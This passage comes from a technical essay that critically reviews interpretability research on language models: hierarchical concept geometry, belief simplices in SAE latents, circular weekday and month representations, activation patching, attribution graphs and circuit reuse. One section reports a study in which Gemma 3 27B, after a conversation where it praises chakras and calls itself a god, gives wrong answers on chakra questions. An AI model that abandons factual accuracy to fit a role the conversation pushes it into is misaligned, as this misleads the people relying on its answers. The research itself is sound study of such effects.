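v_parent·v_child equals v_parent·v_parent, so v_parent·(v_child − v_parent) is zero. The same would be true if the child category were "dog, sandwich, running" and the parent category contained those words plus "France, scientist, diamond".

The random-parent control is also weaker than it looks. If a child and a randomly chosen parent have nothing in common, their dot product is about zero, so the child minus the parent points partly away from the parent. The cosine between that difference and the parent is about −0.71 if the child and parent vectors have equal length. A value far from zero therefore shows only that the random parent lacks the overlap that a true parent has, and shared words alone can create that overlap.

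The separate 70 percent samples are the most informative control. They break the exact overlap between the word lists, so by the same algebra the cosine for shuffled vectors should be −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words, or −0.16 if it has a quarter. This fits the reported value of about −0.2. The cosine for the original vectors stays near zero because the words of a real category share a large common component, so their average hardly depends on which words are sampled. This is evidence of structure the network has learned, but mostly of the same structure already found with the held-out words.

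Park and colleagues also report an intervention in which moving from "plant" toward "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed those of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06. The change is the dot product in step 1, which is the same for every text and comes directly from the unembedding vectors. The result therefore follows from the geometry and isn't separate evidence that the network uses the concepts. The −0.06 average also has a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, so individual pairs often shifted noticeably.

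### Random concepts with the same geometry

Golechha and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that the right angles and simplices also appear where they should not. They ran the original code on categories of emotions and on five lists of unrelated words, one of which had "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The resulting plots looked much like those for animals. They also got similar plots for animal categories after replacing the unembedding vectors with random ones, as in an untrained model.

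Their proof begins with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens:

1. Whitening then makes all the tokens' vectors perpendicular, apart from a tiny correction for subtracting the average.
2. Take six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Invent a category "blegg" containing a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" containing only a.
3. Their category vectors are (a + b + c)/3 and a.
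4. The dot product of the two is 1/3, and so is the dot product of the "blegg" vector with itself. The "blegg" vector is therefore perpendicular to "lant" minus "blegg".

(In the original post the "blegg" vector is the sum a + b + c, which would give −2 in the last step. The average gives zero and also has the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires.)

These steps don't depend on training or on what the tokens mean, so any invented hierarchy passes. Gemma-2B has only 2,048 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens, so whitening can't make all its vectors perpendicular. To complete the argument, Golechha and colleagues therefore use the fact that random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

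Two random directions in a space with many dimensions, such as the 2,304 of Gemma 2 2B, are usually almost perpendicular. Rotating the space so that the first direction is (1, 0, 0, ...) makes the cosine between them equal to the first coordinate of the second. The second direction has length 1, so its 2,304 squared coordinates add up to 1 and average 1/2,304. The cosine is typically about 1/√2,304 = 1/48, or 0.02, so the angle is typically within about 1.2 degrees of a right angle. Even among the 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 random directions, the largest cosine would only be around 0.12. A right angle between two latents is therefore almost no evidence of anything, but a cosine of 0.3 needs an explanation.

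Random points also form simplices. Two points define a line, and the chance that a third falls exactly on it is zero, so three points almost surely form a triangle. A fourth almost surely lies outside the triangle's plane, which makes a tetrahedron, and this continues up to 2,305 points. The simplex will also look nearly regular. The squared distance between two directions of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so with cosines between −0.02 and 0.02, all the sides have lengths between 1.40 and 1.43.

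A commenter on the post adds that the original plots are partly circular. The mammal words help define both the "animal" and "mammal" directions, so they will score highly on both. An arbitrary list of words, such as one beginning with "toaster" and "penguin", would also score highly if it were used in the same way.

The emotion test is less convincing. Golechha and colleagues argue that words for joy should have negative values along the "sadness" direction, but the values were spread around zero. Under Park and colleagues' definition, every word outside a category should score zero, so "bliss" and "table" should both score zero for sadness. The contrast between joy and sadness would appear in the difference between their vectors.

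### What is left of the original claim

The random lists undermine the right angles and the simplices as evidence, but they don't explain all of the WordNet results. Vectors that Park and colleagues estimated from some of a category's words correctly placed the remaining words, but this failed when they shuffled the vectors. A random list should not allow such predictions, since the positions of "toaster" and "penguin" should not help to place "cactus".

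Sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" also had similar vectors. This similarity disappeared after shuffling, while the similarity between parents and children remained. Sibling categories usually share few or no words, so overlapping lists can't easily explain why their vectors are similar. In this case the siblings' departure from a right angle is the better evidence.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, provide a stricter test of the arrangement as a whole. They took 15-word trees from WordNet in which each general word has two more specific words below it. Their theory predicts that the main directions of variation separate broad branches before narrower ones. For example, in a tree of organisms, animals should separate from plants before birds separate from fish. The unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B matched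 these predictions substantially better than the same vectors did when randomly reassigned to words. This is good evidence that the network has learned something about the hierarchy.

Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors built only from a model of how often words occur near each other. The right angles are therefore not evidence that the network needs perpendicular refinements to control its output, which was Park and colleagues' reason for expecting them.

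The whitening method applies only to the final layer, while most SAEs are trained on earlier ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method also covers only single-token concepts, so it can't test whether "Babe Ruth" falls under "baseball player".

### Belief simplices in Gemma-2-9B

A simplex is more interesting if the positions inside it mean something. Suppose a process with three hidden states generates a text, and the reader isn't sure which state the process is in. If the reader gives the states probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, that belief corresponds to a point inside a triangle, at 0.7 times the first corner plus 0.2 times the second plus 0.1 times the third. These weights are the point's barycentric coordinates. Earlier studies found that the activations of small language models trained on artificial data from such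 processes formed such simplices, with coordinates that matched the correct probabilities.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for the same structure in Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows the hidden states. Levinson grouped the 16,384 latents of a layer-20 SAE by their directions, then trained a small network on each group to fit a simplex to its activations. Thirteen groups of 4 to 26 latents looked promising. Eleven of their simplices had three corners and two had four. On a toy model with five known hidden processes, the method had recovered all five, and its coordinates explained an average of 61 percent of the variance in the correct beliefs.

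For the null control, Levinson divided the latents into random groups with the same distribution of sizes and applied the same screening. Three random groups passed, compared with thirteen real ones.

Levinson's main concern is what he calls a tiling artifact. Three latents might respond separately to text in the first, second and third person. Together they would span a triangle, but the network would not be representing any mixture of the three. Levinson reasoned that the best single latent would then predict the next token as well as the coordinates do. The test has four steps:

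1. Choose the 50 possible next tokens whose probabilities vary most.
2. Predict each token's log-probability from the barycentric coordinates, using a linear model and checking it on held-out samples.
3. Do the same with each latent separately and keep the best result.
4. Count how often the coordinates win, and test whether their advantage is statistically significant.

Levinson ran this once on samples near the corners and once on samples in the interior, where mixtures should matter most. Five real groups passed at least one version:

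| Group | Latents | Coordinates win near corners | Coordinates win in the interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Null 512_138 | 51 | 0% | 0% | 0.358 |
| Null 512_345 | 47 | 6% | 0% | 0.150 |
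| Null 768_310 | 17 | 22% | 0% | 0.272 |

According to the caption of the paper's results table, one null group passes in the interior, but the table's rows show no wins for any null group there, with p-values of 1.00, and the main text matches the rows. An appendix also gives slightly lower shares near the corners for two null groups, 2 and 16 percent, but this doesn't affect the outcome.

Levinson treats it as the central finding that five real groups pass and no null groups do, but this is weak evidence because there are only three null groups. If five of the sixteen groups pass and being real makes no difference, there is a 29 percent chance that none of the five is a null group. The p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, come from comparing 50 tokens within one group and don't reduce this uncertainty. The null groups are also mostly larger than the real ones. More latents give the best single latent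 more chances to do well, which probably makes it harder for the coordinates to outperform it. A few dozen null groups matched in size to the real candidates would make the comparison much more informative.

Passing also doesn't rule out tiling. Suppose a text is always in exactly one of three equally common states, and a certain token has log-probabilities of −6, −4 and −2 in them. Three coordinates that add up to 1 contain two independent numbers, which is enough to identify the state and predict all three values perfectly. A latent that is active in only one state can't distinguish the other two, so it explains at most 75 percent of the variance. The coordinates therefore predict better than any single latent, even though the latents only tile the states. The null groups show that this advantage is not automatic, but comparing the coordinates with the best pair of latents would be fairer.

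In the steering test, Levinson pushed the activations toward one corner of the simplex, and another language model judged whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. The eight real groups with clear enough descriptions scored between 0.118 and 0.419. The null groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358, and the best of them beat all but one of the real groups. Each score is the best of nine combinations of method and strength, which raises the scores of real and null groups alike. So for most groups, steering provides no evidence that the simplex is special.

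The exception is group 768_596, which had the highest steering score and also passed the prediction test near the corners. Levinson calls it the only case where the two kinds of evidence agree, but it is also the only group that passed the prediction test and was then steered. The other four groups that passed were not steered because their descriptions were not clear enough.

The group's corners seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. The evaluator could hardly recognize the second-person corner even in unsteered text, so the useful evidence comes from steering between the other two, which succeeded 67 percent of the time in one direction and 43 percent in the other. At each corner, a single latent supplies at least 97 percent of the group's activity. The catalog labels for these latents mention code, charitable donations and conversational phrases, none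 of which obviously concerns grammatical person. Because one latent dominates each corner and the coordinates have no advantage in the interior, the group looks at least as much like tiling as like a belief.

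## Geometry that comes from the statistics of the data

Unlike a simplex, which random points almost always form, a circle with its points in calendar order rarely arises by chance. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) report such circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE latents by the cosine between their directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the directions of greatest variation. In both models, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle for one group, and the months did for another.

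The grouping method selects latents that point in similar directions, so the closeness of the weekdays is no evidence here. Their order is much better evidence, because the method had no information about the calendar. Seven points on a ring have 360 possible orders, ignoring starting point and direction. Engels and colleagues examined up to four planes per group, so the right order would appear by chance at most about once in 90 tries. Twelve months have about 20 million possible orders, so chance is not a serious explanation for their order.

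The positions between days on the ring also make sense. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" lies toward Monday and "very late on Tuesday" toward Wednesday. But Engels and colleagues found few other such shapes that they could interpret among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small.

### From word counts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from how often words occur near each other. For words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that they occur together and PᵢPⱼ the probability expected by chance. They define

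Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is zero at chance and close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ for moderate values. Their key assumption is that M depends only on the distance between two words in the cycle, so that January and February have the same value as November and December.

Suppose each season's name occurs near itself three times as often as chance predicts, near a neighboring season's name 1.5 times as often, and near the opposite season's name exactly as often. Then M is:

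| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, which makes the matrix circulant. The eigenvectors of a matrix are the lists of numbers that it only rescales, and for a symmetric circulant matrix they are sines and cosines. To see why, write C(d) for the entry at distance d in a cycle of n words, and multiply M by the list cos(2πkj/n). The i-th entry of the result is

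Σ_d C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/n) = cos(2πki/n) · Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/n)

The sine terms in the expanded left side cancel because C(d) = C(−d). The remaining sum doesn't depend on i, so it is the rescaling factor, or eigenvalue, λₖ. The same steps work for sines. For the seasons, λ₀ = 1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.8, λ₁ = 1 + 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and λ₂ = 1 − 0.4 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Earlier work on word embedding models such as word2vec showed that each coordinate of a word is approximately its entry in an eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. The λ₀ eigenvector gives all four seasons the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract their average. After scaling, the two λ₁ eigenvectors, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), put the seasons at (0.71, 0), (0, 0.71), (−0.71, 0) and (0, −0.71), which are four points on a circle in the right order. The λ₂ eigenvector puts spring and autumn 0.22 above the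 plane and summer and winter 0.22 below it, which bends the circle into a saddle.

The circle comes first only because co-occurrence falls with distance. If opposite seasons had the value 0.4 and neighbors had 0, λ₁ would be 0.6 and λ₂ would be 1.4. The main direction would put spring and autumn on one side and summer and winter on the other.

### Tests on embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shapes with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with language model activations, and found close agreement. The theory also covers words whose meanings fall along a line, such as historical years. It correctly predicts that the years form an open, rippled curve.

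A more demanding test removed every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia counts. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal too. (The plot left out May, which is also a common verb.) "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Removing the month pairs changes only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, so it barely affects the main eigenvectors. Adding a few highly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, while adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

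In the earlier example of court names and Latin phrases, a shared topic made two unrelated features look connected. Here the shared cause is the time of year, which is what the circle represents. So whether a shared cause undermines a relation depends on what the researcher says the relation means.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. The first four dimensions of the month embeddings matched the prediction with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled month labels. The shuffled score is well above zero because the researchers rotated the points to fit the prediction in both cases.

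They also tested the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Moving all chords up by the same interval, or exchanging major and minor by inversion, should leave the co-occurrence counts roughly unchanged. A matrix with exactly this symmetry explained 82 percent of the variance in the observed co-occurrence matrix, and none of 2,000 random relabelings explained nearly as much. The theory then predicts the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory, and the learned chord vectors matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

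For stars and constellations, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky. The activations of Mistral Large 2 matched positions on the celestial sphere with a cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. The evidence that this geometry comes from text is weaker. Storan and colleagues found a similar but weaker spherical structure in four astronomy books, with a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. They had chosen those four books out of 24 because their word counts correlated with positions in the sky, so the books were likely to show some of the structure.

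### Correlated features that help one another

Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between feature directions, which the usual account of superposition treats as noise, can also be useful. Their networks compress a record of the words in a passage and then rebuild it. "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, so the presence of "December" raises the rebuilt value for "Christmas". This is usually correct, because the two words tend to appear together. When it isn't, a negative bias and a ReLU can remove the false signal.

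The effect is large for some words. The networks could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but the other words improved its reconstruction in 81 percent of the test passages containing it.

The months formed a circle in these networks for the same reason. They also formed a circle in the raw data when Prieto and colleagues plotted the twelve month columns along their main directions of variation. As Prieto and colleagues gave the networks more dimensions, the months' directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared. A missing circle is therefore weak evidence against month features, since a wider network might represent every month without arranging them in a circle.

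### Does the network use the circle?

An untrained network assigns random vectors to words, so nothing places "Monday" near "Tuesday". However, even random attention layers mix in vectors from nearby words, so activations averaged over natural text could pick up some co-occurrence structure without training. Engels and colleagues also found circles in activations on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", where the other words are the same for every day, so the order of the days must come from the trained weights.

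The network therefore learned the circle, but it may have done so only as a by-product of compressing word statistics, as a word embedding does, and may never use the order for anything. GPT-2 small fits this description. It has circles for both weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, which is no better than guessing.

The other reading is that the network computes with the circle. To find the day four days after Friday, it could rotate Friday's position by four steps. Small networks trained only on modular addition do use circular representations. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to say which of two cities lies farther north or west, using data with no correlations between cities. The network learned the cities' coordinates, and its accuracy was still 93 percent when they averaged out everything except those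 coordinates. Removing the coordinates reduced accuracy to 22 percent. They suggest that structure which appears without correlated inputs probably serves a computation. This criterion can't settle how to read the circle of months, because the data are correlated and the task could also use a circle.

Engels and colleagues tested use directly in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which answer about 60 percent of the weekday questions and at least 87 percent of the month questions:

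1. They reduced the activation vectors at the day's token to their five main dimensions and fitted a linear map from these to a circle with the days in order.
2. They moved a vector's position on this circle to the point for another day and replaced everything outside the plane with its average.
3. They checked whether the model now favored the answer for the new day.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector. The plane therefore contains most of the information the model uses about which day the prompt mentions.

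However, the fitting step makes it hard to attribute the intervention's success to the order of the days. The averages for seven days differ in at most six dimensions. If the five main dimensions describe only those differences, a linear map can explain, on average, five sixths of the variance in a shuffled order. Intervening with a shuffled circle might therefore have worked too. This objection applies less to a second experiment, which used the two-dimensional plane from the SAE latents, where a linear map would explain only a third of the variance in a shuffled order on average. Compared with the fitted plane, this plane was nearly as effective in the layer where it was found and much more effective two layers earlier.

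Both experiments show that the model reads the day from the plane, but it could do so with any arrangement of seven distinct points. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined the next step in Llama 3.1 8B and found no rotation. To answer "what month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The main evidence comes from patching, which means copying part of an activation vector from one run of the model into another. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Copying in the other direction, from the August question into an addition problem, tended to make it answer 14 or, oddly, 114, and never made it more likely to name a month. The model combines the two inputs in layer 18, but a circle of months doesn't reliably appear at the final token until layers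 22 to 25.

The addition itself uses other circles. The model represents the sum by its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and larger periods, which suit decimal numbers but not a year of twelve months. 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of the addition, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. Feucht and colleagues also changed the answers about months by steering with these cycles, although they had to make the cycles ten times larger than normal. They studied one model and only questions that involve adding. They didn't determine how the model turns 14 into February, though the later circle of months could play a part.

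A geometric relation that a model uses in computation can still come from word statistics. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), transformers, older recurrent networks and classical word embeddings all learn number representations with strong periods of 2, 5 and 10. Only some of these representations separate the numbers well enough for a linear classifier to read a number's remainder, such as whether it is odd or even. The paper proves that a strong period is necessary for this but not sufficient. Finding the same periodic relation in many models therefore doesn't show that each of them can use it.

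### How an SAE divides a curve

A concept manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a concept varies. An SAE has to build it from straight directions, and it can do so in many equally good ways. Suppose the seven weekdays lie evenly around a circle and an SAE has four latents at right angles to one another within its plane, one of them pointing at Monday. Every day is then an exact sum of one or two latents. A second SAE with its latents turned by one day, so that one points at Tuesday, has the same error, the same number of active latents and the same total activation:

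| Latent | Active in the first SAE on | Active in the second SAE on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunday, Monday, Tuesday | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday |
| 2 | Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday | Wednesday, Thursday, Friday |
| 3 | Wednesday to Saturday | Thursday to Sunday |
| 4 | Friday, Saturday, Sunday | Saturday, Sunday, Monday |

The circle is the same in both, but the latents and their labels are arbitrary, so two training runs can easily disagree about them.

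Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, much as in the table. In shattering, each latent covers its own section, such as a single day. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping sections, and no small group accounts for the whole. In their tests on artificial data, SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution as the number of latents allowed to be active at once increased.

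This setting also changes the relations between the latents. Under capture, the latents for a manifold tend to be active together, while under shattering they exclude one another. Dilution produces a mixture. So a researcher could find a positive link between latents in one SAE and a negative link in another, even though the network's circle is the same.

In Llama 3.1 8B, all five types of SAE tested produced dilution. When the inputs were years, some latents responded to the final digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others responded to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a simpler case from the same research. Two latents labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" lie at opposite ends of a single temperature curve. Someone who read the labels separately could easily mistake the latents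 for unrelated features.

It is safer to measure relations between the model's activation vectors, such as those for "Monday" and "Tuesday", than between SAE latents, because the cosine between two weekday latents depends on how the SAE happened to divide the circle. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that the cosine between activation vectors can reflect the shortest path along the manifold, and so how closely two concepts are related.

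### Real features whose relations change

The opposite error is to reject a real feature because its relations change with the context. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025) arranged common words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid or ring, then gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences in which neighboring words followed one another. With enough text, the model's vectors for the words formed the same grid or ring. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26. These two concepts would fail a test that required them to stay close in every context, although the model still has both.

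Shuffling the days of the week in the same way left the calendar circle in the two main directions of variation and added the new ring in the third and fourth. A researcher who looked only at the first two directions would conclude that the context had changed nothing.

Models can't always use relations they pick up this way. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave similar sequences to four open models. The models continued a sequence well when they could do so immediately, but struggled when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply. They represented the grid about equally well in both cases. In a harder task, the models had to infer a rule such as "move two steps down the grid" from examples. They reached only about 40 percent accuracy on the smallest grid, while some exceeded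 75 percent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates.

Relations can even reverse during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" was enough to reverse the first direction they found. They therefore included opposite-day examples when fitting the direction, so that it would not just track the answer the prompt required.

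The model then processed a conversation in which it appears to praise the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. Correct and incorrect answers to general science questions stayed on their usual sides, but answers to questions about chakras swapped sides. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 78 percent to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99 to 95 percent on the general ones.

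One explanation is that the direction tracks what counts as true for the role the model is playing, so "factual" was always the wrong label. This fits the result from a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, where the representations switched with the speaker. Science-fiction stories, which didn't call for the model to adopt a role, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues measured the direction after the answer, so they couldn't confirm that it influences the model's output.

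In a plain stability check, this direction would be stable on questions about science and unstable on questions about chakras. The role explanation makes a more precise prediction, which a researcher could test on new conversations. Answers should swap sides only on questions where the role conflicts with the facts, and they should swap back when the role ends.

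## Causal relations that recur across inputs

Co-activation and geometry describe a network's activity but don't show that one part of the network affects another. To show that, researchers have to change something and measure the result, which they do one input at a time. This leaves open whether the units that produce "Beijing" on one prompt play any part in producing "Madrid" on the next.

### Activation patching

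Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe activation patching as three runs of the model. For the question about China's capital they would be:

1. A clean run on "The capital city of China is", in which the researcher stores every activation.
2. A corrupt run on an altered prompt with a different answer, such as the same question about Spain.
3. A patched run on the clean prompt, in which one component's activation takes its value from the corrupt run and the rest of the computation proceeds normally.

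If the log-probability of "Beijing" falls sharply in the patched run, the component matters for that answer on that prompt. Patching in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupt one, tests whether the component's clean activation is enough to restore "Beijing". A component is usually an attention head or an MLP block, the part of a layer that contains its neurons and processes each token separately.

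A model has hundreds of components and hundreds of thousands of neurons, and each needs its own patched run. Large studies therefore estimate the effect:

score = (corrupt activation − clean activation) · (gradient of the answer's log-probability)

The gradient measures how fast the log-probability changes as the activation changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every unit. The estimate fails where the response is flat. Suppose the log-probability rises in step with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays level, and the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one. Real patching lowers the log-probability by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the score is zero. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With activations of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 at those points, the average gradient is 0.4 and the score is −1.2,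 much closer to the real change of −1. RelP keeps the formula but changes the rules for passing credit backward through the layers.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph also shows how latents affect one another. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, build theirs from transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from the block's input. The procedure has four steps:

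1. Replace each MLP block with its transcoder, so that the block's output becomes a sum of a few latents' directions, Σ fᵢdᵢ + b.
2. Run the prompt and freeze the attention pattern, which determines the tokens that each position reads from. The paths between latents are now linear.
3. Choose a target, usually the score of the next token, and trace backward which latents contributed to it and which earlier latents contributed to those.
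4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the target.

If a "Texas" latent has activation 2, and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the input direction of a later "Austin" latent, the edge between them in the attribution graph has weight 1. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that the graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B still has 600 to 5,000 latents after some pruning, and that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph. Each graph describes one prompt in a modified copy of the network, so its edges are predictions about the original network until someone tests them there.

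### Reuse and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define two measures that separate recurring structure from structure that belongs to a task. Both start from a circuit for each prompt, made of the units with the highest scores. The task circuit contains every unit that appears in at least a chosen share of those circuits, here half. Reuse is the average fraction of a prompt's circuit that lies in the task circuit. Here is a made-up example with seven components, a to g:

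| Prompt | Circuit | Part in the task circuit (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| 47 + 63 | a, b, c, d | 3 of 4 |
| 12 + 35 | a, b, c, e | 3 of 4 |
| 58 + 21 | a, b, f, g | 2 of 4 |

Reuse is 0.67. If a component had to appear in every circuit, only a and b would qualify and reuse would be 0.5.

The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average drop on that task when other tasks' circuits are ablated. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points, and ablating the circuits for two other tasks lowers it by 10 and 20, the gap is 65 points. If ablating the other two circuits instead lowers it by 78 and 80, the gap is only 1 point, so ablating the "addition circuit" harms addition barely more than ablating the others does.

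### Consistent circuits that fit any task

Li and Subramani measured both in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, easy science exam questions, hard science exam questions, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Anna gave a book to" with the right name. For each task they extracted circuits from 1,000 prompts, keeping the top 10 percent of units each time, and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

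| Units | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components recur on most prompts, but performance on a task drops almost as much when another task's circuit is removed as when its own is. The gap between these two drops is larger under RelP, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points each. Circuits of neurons recur less consistently across prompts, but removing a task's own circuit hurts performance much more than removing another task's. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

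Some of the high reuse follows from how few MLP blocks there are. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a 10 percent circuit has 24 places, and EAP-IG gives 20 or more of them to MLP blocks on average. If it filled all 24 places with MLP blocks picked at random, each block would appear in about 92 percent of the circuits, all 26 would enter the task circuit, and reuse would be 100 percent. If each prompt's circuit were instead a random tenth of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits, and reuse would be zero. The 3.9 percent reuse for neurons is therefore small but above its random baseline, while the 88.6 percent for heads and MLP blocks may be little better than what a fixed preference for MLP blocks would produce.

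Training doesn't raise reuse either. In OLMo-2-1B, whose training checkpoints are public, reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, though accuracy stayed around chance for most of training.

The choice of attribution method affected the circuits more than the choice of task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Campbell and Fiske found the same pattern with the activity wheel, where measures of hunger and thirst from one apparatus agreed better than measures of hunger from two. Someone who used only EAP-IG would see very stable circuits, but much of that stability would come from the method.

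A component that recurs on every addition prompt supports the label "addition" only if it recurs less often on other tasks. If it recurs equally often on every task, the likelihood ratio for that label is 1, so the recurrence doesn't support the label. The component may still be real in that the network uses it. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start-of-text marker. Li and Subramani suggest that such components do general work that every task needs.

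The components that only one of two tasks uses also don't isolate the missing task-specific part. Ablating them usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the task that uses them. Addition was the exception, as these components accounted for 95 percent of its accuracy and 25 percent of accuracy on the other tasks.

To show that the task circuits matter at all, Li and Subramani also ablated random sets with the same number and types of components, which usually did less damage than ablating the circuits. In Gemma, an exact match is impossible because a circuit that includes more than half of the 26 MLP blocks leaves too few for the control. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much these particular components matter.

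In Gemma 2 2B, SAE latents behaved much like neurons. Their mean reuse was 17.3 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3 percent of baseline accuracy for latents and 29.7 percent for neurons. Latent circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, which makes them easier to read.

On indirect object identification (IOI), ablating the 256 latents in the task circuit, which recur across prompts, left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each prompt's own top latents instead cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Keeping only the shared latents would therefore discard the ones that select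 the name.

### Different circuits, same computation

Low reuse can also be misleading, since a network may perform the same computation through circuits that look different. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. They drew the words from four bands of training-data frequency, plus a control that mixed the bands, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75. Their extraction method, ACDC, tests connections one at a time and removes a connection if replacing its signal with the one from a corrupted input barely changes the output.

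In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands shared 37 percent of their edges, and circuits from the same band shared 39 percent. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Across the five models, the difference between these two kinds of overlap was statistically reliable but small (0.013 to 0.032), roughly the size of the variation between repeated extractions.

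Makou and colleagues then tested whether edges found in only one band help only that band. They started from the edges common to all conditions, added one band's own edges, and divided the gain in accuracy on other bands by the gain on that band. A ratio of 1 means the edges help every band equally. The ratios ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. Adding the same number of random edges produced almost no gain. Only 1 to 2 percent of the band-specific edges appeared in all three extractions.

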